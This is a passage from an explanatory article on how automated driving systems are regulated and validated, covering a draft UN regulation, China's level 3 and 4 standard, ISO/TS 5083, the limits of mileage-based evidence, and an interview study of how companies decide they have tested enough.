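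The performance requirements are qualitative. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". This resembles the aim of RSS, but the draft doesn't prescribe RSS or any other technology. Authorities can demand further tests if the evidence doesn't convince them. A manufacturer may still use a statistical claim about test kilometres, but it has to explain why the claim supports its safety case.

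This flexibility lets authorities consider evidence that no fixed test would include, but two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car. To make decisions more consistent, the drafters prepared a guidance document covering evidence, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists for the forum's November session. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but described them as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

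The new framework does not cover assistance systems, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so it doesn't settle the European dispute over Tesla's system. A separate UN regulation covers systems that steer and control speed for a driver, and its text on EUR-Lex states that the driver remains responsible.

China has gone further with a mandatory national standard for level 3 and level 4 systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the person meant to take over from a level 3 system doesn't respond, the car must be able to bring itself to a state of minimal risk.

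### Test driving for level 3

ISO/TS 5083 gives manufacturers more detailed guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems. It covers risk criteria, validation metrics, safety cases for specific features and environments, and monitoring after deployment, according to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, 2026). As a technical specification, it is not legally binding.

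The draft suggests about as much real-world test driving for level 3 as for level 2, which looks odd if the purpose is to demonstrate a low rate of harm. If a system of each kind passes the same 300,000 km test as the taxis above, and the level 2 driver corrects 99 percent of errors, the test bounds the rate of uncorrected errors at one per 10 million km for level 2 and one per 100,000 km for level 3. The level 3 test therefore supports a claim about harm that is a hundred times weaker.

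The suggestion makes more sense if engineers use the drive mainly to search for unknown problems and to check their simulations. The manufacturer then can't cite the distance driven as evidence that level 3 is as safe as level 2, and the other parts of the safety case have to provide that evidence.

### How companies decide they have enough evidence

Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners for *In the Driver's Seat*, averaging about an hour each. The practitioners develop or test automated driving systems, each at a different company, in six countries. The researchers found seven of the nine through their own contacts and didn't inspect the companies' test records. The study can therefore show how some companies say they decide, but not how common each practice is in the industry.

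None of the nine described a single threshold for deciding when testing is sufficient. Companies compare results with requirements they set before testing, and look at measures such as collisions, success rates and scenario coverage. Two practitioners said they relied partly on engineering experience when it was unclear whether they had tested enough. Two also said that time and resources influence how much they test. Schedules can therefore affect the evidence for safety, which gives outside auditors a reason to ask why a company stopped testing when it did.

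Some developers still consider mileage. Two practitioners described a criterion of data saturation, under which a system progresses once it has covered enough distance and continues to behave as expected. One practitioner's company releases systems in stages, each with a mileage target. The other practitioner said it was difficult to determine how much road testing is enough to call a system mature. Consistent behaviour over a long distance is useful evidence about common situations, but not about very rare causes of failure.

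Song and colleagues identified 13 problems that limit testing or confidence in its results. The practitioners had responses to several, such as adding scenarios from real driving and making simulated sensors more realistic. They reported no generally effective solution for occasional failures that can't be reproduced. Repairs for such failures are also hard to check, because an error that happened once in 100,000 km may not return in the next 100,000 km even if nobody has fixed it.

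They had no general solution for acceptance criteria or for safety arguments about learning-based systems either. One practitioner's company organises its evidence in goal structuring notation, a standard way of drawing a safety case as a diagram of claims and evidence. That practitioner said the diagram does not define what counts as "safe enough", and that deciding this may require ethical, legal and organisational judgement.
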